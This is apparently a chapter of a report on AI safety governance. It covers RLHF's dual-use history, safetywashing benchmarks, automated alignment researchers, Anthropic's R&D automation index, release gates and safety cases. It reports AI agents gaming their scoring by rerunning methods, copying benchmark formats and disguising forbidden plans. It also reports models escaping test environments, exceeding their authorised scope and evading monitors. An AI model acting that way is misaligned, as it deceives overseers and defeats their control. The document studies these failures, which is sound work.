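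Another drawback of waiting for incidents is that a company can react only to the ones it notices. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to notice some of theirs. A company with poor monitoring will notice fewer incidents and so have fewer reasons to pause, although it probably needs to pause more.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company's ability to monitor its models by reading their reasoning is gradually diminishing, and that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit how fast AI can advance. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share minimum safety standards. A company could formalize this limit with a rule that no large training run starts until its monitors have caught an agreed proportion of staged escapes. If the monitors fell short, the run would have to wait even if nothing had gone wrong, so managers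 who wanted to keep to their schedule would have a good reason to give the monitoring team more chips.

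## When one piece of research serves both safety and capabilities

A single technique can serve both safety and capabilities, so the two kinds of work don't always compete. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers who worried about the dangers of AI developed it to make models do what people want. It also helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. People who care about AI safety still disagree about whether developing RLHF did more good than harm.

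### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF turns those preferences into a reward. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), at OpenAI, described a version with three steps in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*:

1. Contractors write good answers to a set of requests, and a pre-trained model learns to imitate them.
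2. The model writes several answers to each of many new requests, and contractors rank them. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer.
3. The first model answers more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score.

If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, it is predicting that a person will prefer A with probability

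P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible. In the third step, the first model learns to make this quantity as large as it can:

r − β·D

Here *r* is the reward model's score, *D* is how far the model has moved from the version produced in step one, and β is the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the model tends to find strange answers that the reward model overrates, much as agents exploit flaws in their training environments.

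Contractors preferred the answers of a model trained with this method to those of GPT-3, which had only been pre-trained, even though the first had only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Giving the largest model this extra training took less than 2 per cent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-3.

Paul Christiano first wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he explains that he thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people, perhaps with AI help, to judge what a model does and train it to do what they rate highly. He had planned to start with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. More ambitious ideas need the same machinery.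 In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides so that a person can judge a question too hard to settle unaided. Christiano thought it would be hard to make progress on these ideas before somebody had made the basic version work.

### Whether it sped up the race

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, the fastest growth its analysts could recall for a consumer internet app.

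Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued the critics' case in the comments under Christiano's post. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI and started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that this had brought forward the arrival of very powerful AI by 8 to 16 weeks. He was even more worried about the number of companies drawn in, because AI would be harder to regulate with both Google and Microsoft committed to developing it.

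Christiano replied that RLHF hadn't yet mattered much commercially. He thought that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, and guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought it forward by a few days.

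Both men looked for evidence by comparing products. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people rated highly, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons of the two that showed real but modest differences. Habryka pointed to Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that insulted and threatened some users in early 2023. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and that the result was commercially useless.

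Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF. The two OpenAI models may have learned from different data, and Habryka was relying on a guess by another commentator, Gwern, about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Gwern also pointed out that the OpenAI comparison used average scores on ordinary tasks, which are a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people are trying to make it misbehave. A large company has to worry about that behavior before a launch, so RLHF may have been worth more commercially than the modest differences suggest.

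### What would have happened otherwise

Much of the dispute depends on whether someone else would have developed RLHF, and how soon. Habryka noted that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, and that many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind described a similar assistant, Sparrow, in September 2022, but Geoffrey Irving, one of the people behind it, had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. Christiano thought a team like the one that built ChatGPT would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good.

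One commenter argued that if RLHF was bound to happen, Christiano's work made no difference, and if it wasn't, the work did harm by increasing capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that this is the main effect anyone has in science. But doing it sooner brings forward the harm as well as the benefit. If OpenAI's researchers brought RLHF forward by a year, companies got an extra year to sell better chatbots, and safety researchers got an extra year to build on the technique. The net effect depends on which group made better use of that year.

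Christiano conceded that he had expected techniques such as debate to start producing interesting results on fairly small models, and that he had underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up work did poorly on GPT-3 and only began to succeed later. Safety researchers might therefore have lost little by waiting until companies developed RLHF for their own reasons.

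Other parts of the dispute don't depend on what anyone else would have done. Some critics say that RLHF teaches models to look good, which hides problems without solving them. Christiano agrees that some bad behaviour looks fine, but replies that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading its human supervisors. Experiments can test both claims.

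The two sides disagree over whether ChatGPT saved the industry a few weeks or a few months, which is a smaller gap than the tone of the debate suggests, and both estimates are little more than guesses. Habryka's worry about the extra companies is harder to quantify but may be more important, because in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, more teams mean a higher chance of disaster.

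### Alignment tax and capability externalities

An alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a company gives up to make a model safer. A capability externality is a gain in general capability as a by-product of safety research. RLHF produced both. Ouyang and colleagues found that it made their model worse at some standard academic tests, though they recovered much of the loss by mixing pre-training text back into the training. The training also made the model far more useful to customers.

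A company may refuse a safety method that takes much more compute or makes its models perform worse, or drop it when a rival gets close. It will need no persuading to adopt one that improves its product. So the safety methods that spread most easily are often the ones that do most to speed up capabilities. OpenAI, for example, needed a company rule to make its teams accept monitoring that adds 20 per cent to their compute, but not to make them use RLHF.

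In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika argued that researchers should choose methods that improve safety relative to general capability, so a method that raises both together doesn't count for much. One way to measure this is to look at how much safety scores have risen with capability in past models. For example, with invented figures, each extra point of capability might usually have brought 0.8 points of safety.

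| | Starting model | After method A | After method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | 50 | 65 | 51 |
| Safety score | 40 | 53 | 46 |
| Safety score expected from capability alone | 40 | 52 | 40.8 |
| Safety beyond what capability explains | 0 | 1 | 5.2 |

Method A raises the safety score by 13 points, more than twice as much as method B, but any equally capable model would probably have gained 12 of those points. Companies have strong reasons to develop method A anyway, but they might never have pursued the gain from method B. Since safety researchers are scarce, they should work on B.

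People using the model today would still be better off with A, because its safety score is 7 points higher. Hendrycks and Mazeika's test makes sense only if greater capability brings dangers that the safety score leaves out, such as a model's ability to break into other companies' computers. Christiano would also question how much capability externalities matter in total. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so he expects their accidental contribution to be small. That is a reasonable starting assumption, though RLHF shows that one technique can matter more than the number of people who worked on it would suggest.

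### The safetywashing study

The test requires a safety score that measures something other than capability. In 2024, Ren, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the field's benchmarks provided one. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, is named after the practice of presenting capability progress, or token effort, as safety progress.

Ren and colleagues first collected the scores of dozens of language models on common tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that captured the most variation between models, and used this sum as a general capability score. It captured about three-quarters of the variation, because a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

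Next, they ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed. The usual formula for this, Spearman's rank correlation, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take five models in order of capability. If a safety benchmark ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, so the benchmark has added almost nothing to the capability ranking. If it ranks them 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, then Σd² is 26 and ρ is −0.3, so it is measuring something else.

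| Benchmarks that closely followed capability | Benchmarks that didn't, or that moved the opposite way |
|---|---|
| Questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Resisting jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get past a model's safeguards |
| Judging everyday moral situations (ETHICS) | Avoiding harmful acts in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) |
| Older tests that use deliberately misleading text | Lacking knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, which got worse as models improved |

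Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Whether it tracked capability depended on the formula used to measure it. The Brier score, a popular measure that also rewards correct answers, tracked capability closely, but a purer measure of calibration error didn't.

The models in the study are long out of date, but later results support its distinction. In 2025, many of the same researchers published MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, which helps explain why a test of misconceptions had tracked capability. In a 2026 study, automated researchers improved models on ten kinds of safety benchmark while the models' general capability stayed about the same or fell slightly.

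A property can improve with capability and still be important. A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug needs a true answer, whether the model became more truthful through safety research or a bigger training run. Ren and colleagues didn't deny this. They argued that a company shouldn't present a higher TruthfulQA score as evidence that its safety team is succeeding, and that the team should probably work on problems that scaling alone won't fix.

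The correlation also describes models that existed in 2024 and might not hold for later ones. A future model might know more about common misconceptions but also have learned when lying is useful. Nor does a low correlation prove that a benchmark is good, since one that produced random numbers would have a correlation near zero.

### Interpretability, evaluations and robustness

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could show that a model is planning to deceive its users, but understanding why a model works can also help engineers build a better one. For example, Anthropic's researchers found small circuits, called induction heads, that let a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in a text. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used a test based on these circuits to identify what an alternative type of language model lacked, then redesigned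 it to fill the gap. Their work didn't lead companies to abandon the standard design, so it shows that interpretability can help capabilities, but not that it has helped them much.

Evaluations help capabilities work by giving developers a target. Engineers can use a test that shows where agents fail to decide what to fix, and if a computer can score it, they may be able to train models on similar tasks. Good results are also useful in marketing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours as a sign of its models' progress, although METR runs such tests to warn of danger. The mechanism is convincing, since most AI researchers try to raise benchmark scores. It's much less clear that safety evaluations have sped up capabilities work, because companies would otherwise have used other tests.

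Making a model robust means making it behave well when its input is unusual or hostile. A customer is more likely to let an agent read company email if a stranger can't take control of it with a hidden instruction, so robustness can determine whether a demonstration becomes a product. But robustness can also reduce accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) showed that image classifiers trained to resist small, deliberate distortions did worse on ordinary pictures. The evidence for this loss comes from experiments, though on much simpler systems than today's, while the case for the commercial benefit rests mainly on common sense about what customers will buy.

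A company that wants to know how much its safety research helps its capabilities could ask the engineers of each new model which safety results they used. This would take little effort, and the company would learn more from it than from arguing about whole fields of research.

### When AI systems do the research

Until recently, the competition between safety and capabilities work was mostly over researchers' time. AI companies now assign much of their research to AI agents, which can do either kind of work and cost far less than the people who do both.

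In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents could do alignment research. Their agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the work was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They chose ten failures:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in documents or web pages
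- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- reward hacking
- hiding uncertainty

For each failure, four agents reviewed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write it up and submit its code to a monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard. They couldn't use a stronger model to produce the training data, so any improvement had to come from the method itself.

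The score for each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that the method had closed. A model that started at 0.4 out of 1 and reached 0.7 had closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root, so an agent couldn't win by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the others. Closing 0.9, 0.6 and 0 of the gap on three benchmarks gives a combined score of zero, although the ordinary average is 0.5.

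For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also improved almost all the results in Petri, a tool that uses AI models to invent situations that provoke bad behaviour and to judge the responses.

### Agents compared with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for the researchers.

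At the study's rates of about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a person, five agents working for 6.4 hours each cost about $130, while one person working for eight hours cost $1,200. These figures exclude the cost of the chips used for training.

The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best, so some of the agents' winning margin is luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the best score would still be almost 8 points above average. That could explain a narrow win but probably not the difference on deception. A fairer trial would give people the same chips and two days to revise their ideas. It would also include researchers from leading companies, who might have done better.

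The agents didn't seem to need human guidance either. Chen and colleagues gave the agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data raised the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model.

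The study probably found an alignment tax as well. A method counted as valid only if it caused no clear drop in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following, but the tests were so small that this check could miss drops of up to 11 to 13 points. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but all ten would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 tries if the comparisons were independent. They weren't fully independent, because they involved only five starting models, but a small real loss seems likely.

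A monitor also found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent ran the same method again hoping for a better score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a winning method, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

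The biggest limitation is that all ten failures already had benchmarks, so an agent could tell within the hour whether a method had worked. Anthropic's earlier *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described agents working on a more open-ended problem, how to supervise AI systems smarter than people. Anthropic says the agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, but that task also had a score. Nobody has an equivalent score for whether a model will stay honest over weeks of unsupervised work.

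The system Chen and colleagues built is an example of research that serves both safety and capabilities. If someone replaced the safety benchmarks with programming tests, the same agents could use the forum and leaderboard to search for ways to make a model more capable.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a figure for how much of the company's AI research and development its own models perform. The index uses a scale from AL0 to AL5 that the research group Epoch AI developed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most:

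| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | Over 90% at this level or above |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a brief instruction, while a person supervises | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without people | None |

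Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records, which is probably better than asking staff how much AI helps them. METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in a risk report, provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. But Anthropic's own models rated the records, and a small change in how they apply "leads" could move the result by several points. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check its figures, and they could start by rating a sample of the same tasks.

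The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks, the company might finish its next model much sooner or hardly any sooner, depending on what the other tasks are. METR studied this inside Anthropic in the autumn. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

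### When labour is cheap

A research project needs more than labour. When one part of a job becomes much faster, the other parts limit the total, a principle that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

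Compute is the other scarce input, because an agent that proposes 100 experiments still needs chips to run them. Researchers disagree about how much compute limits progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. The post calculates that this would mean making staff about 40 times as fast, but argues that about five times would be enough. METR reportedly found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders can't see the evidence on which input is scarcest.

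The same agents might help some projects more than others. In an invented example, each project would take 100 days without AI, and agents do the coding and routine experiments ten times as fast.

| Project | Coding and routine work | Waiting for compute | Human judgement | Total with agents | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising a programming score | 60 days → 6 | 30 days | 10 days | 46 days | 2.2 times |
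| Reducing sycophancy, with a good benchmark | 70 days → 7 | 20 days | 10 days | 37 days | 2.7 times |
| Finding out whether a model hides its aims | 40 days → 4 | 20 days | 40 days | 64 days | 1.6 times |

Optimists about safety can point to the second row. Safety has long been short of people, and McAleese estimates that it has about 600 full-time technical researchers worldwide. One company can run far more agents than that. Mint reports that about 30,000 were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Many safety experiments also need little compute, so they should gain from cheap labour sooner than large training runs do. In one week in July, safety work received about 6 per cent of Anthropic's compute for AI research, and about 12 per cent of the compute for research that AI was driving. Anthropic cautions, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, that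 compute is an imperfect measure of a company's attention to safety.

The last row is the pessimists' case. Many of the most important safety questions need human judgement, and agents produce far more work than people can read. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 reach a person. That may be a sensible use of limited attention, but a problem that the automated reviewers misunderstand can stay hidden among the rest. Groups of agents may also need closer supervision than single agents, because Anthropic found that teams produced more effective but less aligned solutions.

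Chen and colleagues share part of this worry. Serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing one fix could take many long runs, while a programming score is available quickly. They expect alignment research to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capabilities. This is the multitask problem again, except that a conscientious engineer may spend an afternoon on something nobody measures, while an agent told to raise a score has little reason to.

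On present evidence, the pessimists seem more likely to be right. Agents have done well at safety problems with a good metric, but most capabilities work has one too, and companies have stronger commercial reasons to assign agents to it. Better safety benchmarks would narrow the gap, though somebody has to build them and check that they measure more than general capability. In the meantime, a company can decide how many agents, chips and reviewers' hours go to safety. It should set aside reviewers' hours first, because they are the hardest to increase.

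## Who can stop a training run or a release

A reviewer who finds a serious fault in a model can't do much about it unless somebody is able and willing to stop the work. A company could hire a hundred more testers and give them all the computing power they ask for, and the launch would still go ahead if the only person who could delay it had promised investors a June release. NASA had a large safety staff when it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and the accident inquiry looked closely at why that staff had so little influence.

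### What NASA's safety staff lacked

A piece of insulating foam came off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, but the shuttle's managers never obtained any. Columbia broke up while re-entering the atmosphere on 1 February 2003, and all seven astronauts died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that the shuttle's safety staff were funded by the programme they were supposed to check and couldn't carry out detailed analyses of their own. Cost and schedule could therefore affect their judgement without anybody intending it. In a meeting, a safety officer could either endorse the engineers' work or argue against people who had far more data. The engineers who were worried about the foam strike had a similar problem. Managers in effect expected them to prove that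 the shuttle was unsafe, when the normal practice was to require proof that it was safe. The engineers couldn't prove it was unsafe without pictures of the wing.

The Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set the technical requirements, check that each shuttle was ready to launch and decide on every waiver. The shuttle programme could no longer approve its own waivers, the practice that had led to the normalisation of deviance.

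NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer before the shuttle flew again in 2005, but soon replaced it with a less centralised arrangement. Engineering, safety and medical specialists at NASA's centres now hold the authority, and their funding is separate from that of the projects they check. A project manager needs their agreement before accepting a risk to safety. Either side can take a disagreement up the hierarchy, as far as NASA's administrator. This arrangement is weaker than the one recommended, because the specialists work at the same centres as the projects and the administrator who settles the hardest disagreements also answers for NASA's schedule.

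### Release gates at three companies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets out who does what before a release. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but began rewriting it in August.

At OpenAI, staff write a report on what the model can do and, if it might cross a danger threshold, another on the safeguards. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. A committee of the board can review the decision and ask for reports, and the full board can reverse it. OpenAI announced the board committee in May 2024 and gave it oversight of major model releases (OpenAI, 2025).

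Under Anthropic's policy in mid-2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to stop a training run or a release. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework relied on internal councils for that decision.

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards | Staff who test the model and write a safety case |
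| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group | Experts inside the company and sometimes outside it | No separate adviser |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designated person | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal council, such as the AGI Safety Council |
| Who can overrule | The board | The board, through its general powers | Not specified |
| What the board sees | The process, and any reports its committee asks for | The decision and the evidence, before release | Not specified |

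Anthropic also had to send its decision to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and chooses some of its directors. Anthropic has since replaced this policy with version 3.0, so the table shows the gate's original design, and some steps may have changed.

OpenAI's advisory group has less independence than the Columbia Board wanted for NASA. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one year at a time, chooses who chairs the group and decides how much money and staff the safeguards get. Under the framework, leadership can also make decisions without consulting the group, so the group cannot "filibuster", and the group's recommendations should be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

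There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision with the chief executive. A safety group with an absolute veto might block too much, because people whose only job is to prevent accidents take the blame if they approve a dangerous model but lose nothing if they block a safe one. The chief executive has to consider both mistakes, but also has the most to gain from a launch.

A company could let the chief executive overrule the advisory group but make doing so harder, as internet companies do with their error budgets. The chief executive would have to send written reasons to the board's committee a week before the release. Kroll and colleagues recommend giving safety staff senior positions and rewarding "curmudgeons", their term for relentlessly critical thinkers. They also warn that risk management may become an end in itself. If a gate has approved every model for three years, the approvals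 alone don't show whether it is working well or has become a formality.

### Who the safety staff report to

OpenAI changed its safety department's reporting line in July 2026. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was leaving and that the department would move under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would give safety engineers an earlier say in how the company develops, designs and launches models.

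Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's reply that the team still exists. OpenAI kept the post of Head of Preparedness.

Putting research and safety under one person conflicts with the Columbia Board's advice, because the same manager is responsible for progress and for the checks that delay it. But this arrangement gives the person in charge of safety direct power over researchers. Glaese used that power in August. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, she said people couldn't proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

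If safety and capabilities have separate managers, the head of safety might have to ask someone else to stop the work, but a serious disagreement would probably reach the chief executive. When one manager weighs a training run's value against its danger, nobody else may learn that the decision was close.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A board may also have less power in practice than it has by law. In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and investors had no formal say in its decisions. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it.

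Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to resign. Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered them jobs, and a planned sale of employees' shares would have valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that Ilya Sutskever, who reportedly played a key part in the dismissal, later supported Altman's return. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat on the board, and Altman regained his own seat in March 2024.

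The directors had the authority to dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't run the company without its researchers. A decision to halt a training run could meet the same resistance if enough employees own shares whose value depends on the run.

However, the dismissal didn't test a release gate. A law firm that reviewed it concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, the board couldn't have stopped that release, because it lacked the feedback that any controller needs.

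Under the current framework, OpenAI's board can reverse a single decision, which is less drastic than dismissing a chief executive and so perhaps easier. Employees are unlikely to threaten to resign over a month's delay to one model. Outsiders could better judge the board's oversight if OpenAI published how often the board had reversed or changed a decision.

### Astra and the model after it

If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified the safeguards that such a model needs. In 2025, OpenAI had no model at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one.

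On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework later that month. On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model because it had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra that week with safeguards it considered sufficient.

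OpenAI itself therefore judged how dangerous the model was, decided which safeguards it needed and judged that they were good enough. The release may still have been justified, since OpenAI had held back a good deal of work on Astra in the meantime and the public version refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks. But the rule to halt development turned out to depend on how quickly OpenAI could write new standards.

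Outsiders with reservations could not have stopped the release. Under the framework, the advisory group may ask for independent opinions as part of the evidence it considers. There was also concern inside the company. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi describes Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's safety team, as one of its louder voices on the difficulty of aligning and monitoring Astra.

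A few weeks later, OpenAI scrapped the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety concerns, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

This is evidence that OpenAI can refuse to release a model it had planned to sell. But OpenAI made this decision during the September pause, just after another agent had got onto the internet, when a launch would have been unusually embarrassing. It was also already selling Astra, so it probably lost less by holding back Astra's successor than it would have by holding back Astra.

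Neither decision shows how much power the advisory group has. If it recommended releasing Astra and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, the leadership agreed with it both times. Its power would be clearer from cases where it and the leadership disagreed. The framework requires OpenAI to record the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, but OpenAI promises the public only its own reasons for a release. Publishing the group's recommendation with those reasons would take little effort and would reveal any disagreement.

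### Safety cases before training

A release gate cannot prevent an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, because the prototype that did most of the damage was never meant for release. Some companies have therefore started to ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If managers have to accept a safety case before a training run starts or continues, the people who want the run must show that it is safe, rather than leaving others to prove that it is dangerous, as engineers had to do with the space shuttle Columbia.

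OpenAI's training guidelines, published on 29 September 2026, apply only to reinforcement learning. They include red-teaming the test environments, keeping tamper-proof records of agents' activity, and automatically pausing a run when a serious alert comes in. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process and was requiring stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, which it admitted would slow its releases.

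A simple safety case for a training run might make three claims, with figures invented here for illustration:

- the model tries to leave its test environment in 1 run out of 1,000
- the environment fails to hold it in 1 attempt out of 100
- the monitor misses 1 escape out of 10

If the claims are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a million per run. Over the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed after its incidents, the expected number of unnoticed escapes would be 0.14. But the models most inclined to escape may also be best at misleading the monitor. If the monitor misses half of their escapes instead of a tenth, the expected number rises to 0.7. Anthropic's monitors had this kind of weakness, since those that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case.

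OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Before training starts, there is no model to test, so an early case has to rely on how previous models behaved and how well the environment would contain one that behaved worse. Staff then have to revise the case as results come in. The company also needs to decide before the run which results would stop it, or people may find reasons to continue once they have spent the money.

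Someone also has to judge the safety case. In Britain, a nuclear operator writes its own, but a government regulator can refuse permission to proceed. At an AI company, the people who write the safety case and the people who judge it may work for the same vice president.

OpenAI's "Control Room" can now stop further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order. The control is built into the systems that run the models, so it works even if the team running the job never wrote a way to shut it down. In July, OpenAI's responders took more than five hours after the last alarm to begin stopping ExploitGym. Most of that delay came before anyone gave the order, so a faster switch wouldn't have prevented it.

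### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company signed assessment agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked these assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which the company had accepted independent checks on its safety controls.

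| Assessor | What it examines | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which employees they may talk to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
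| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings |

Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access is nothing like an employee's. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody gets access to the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

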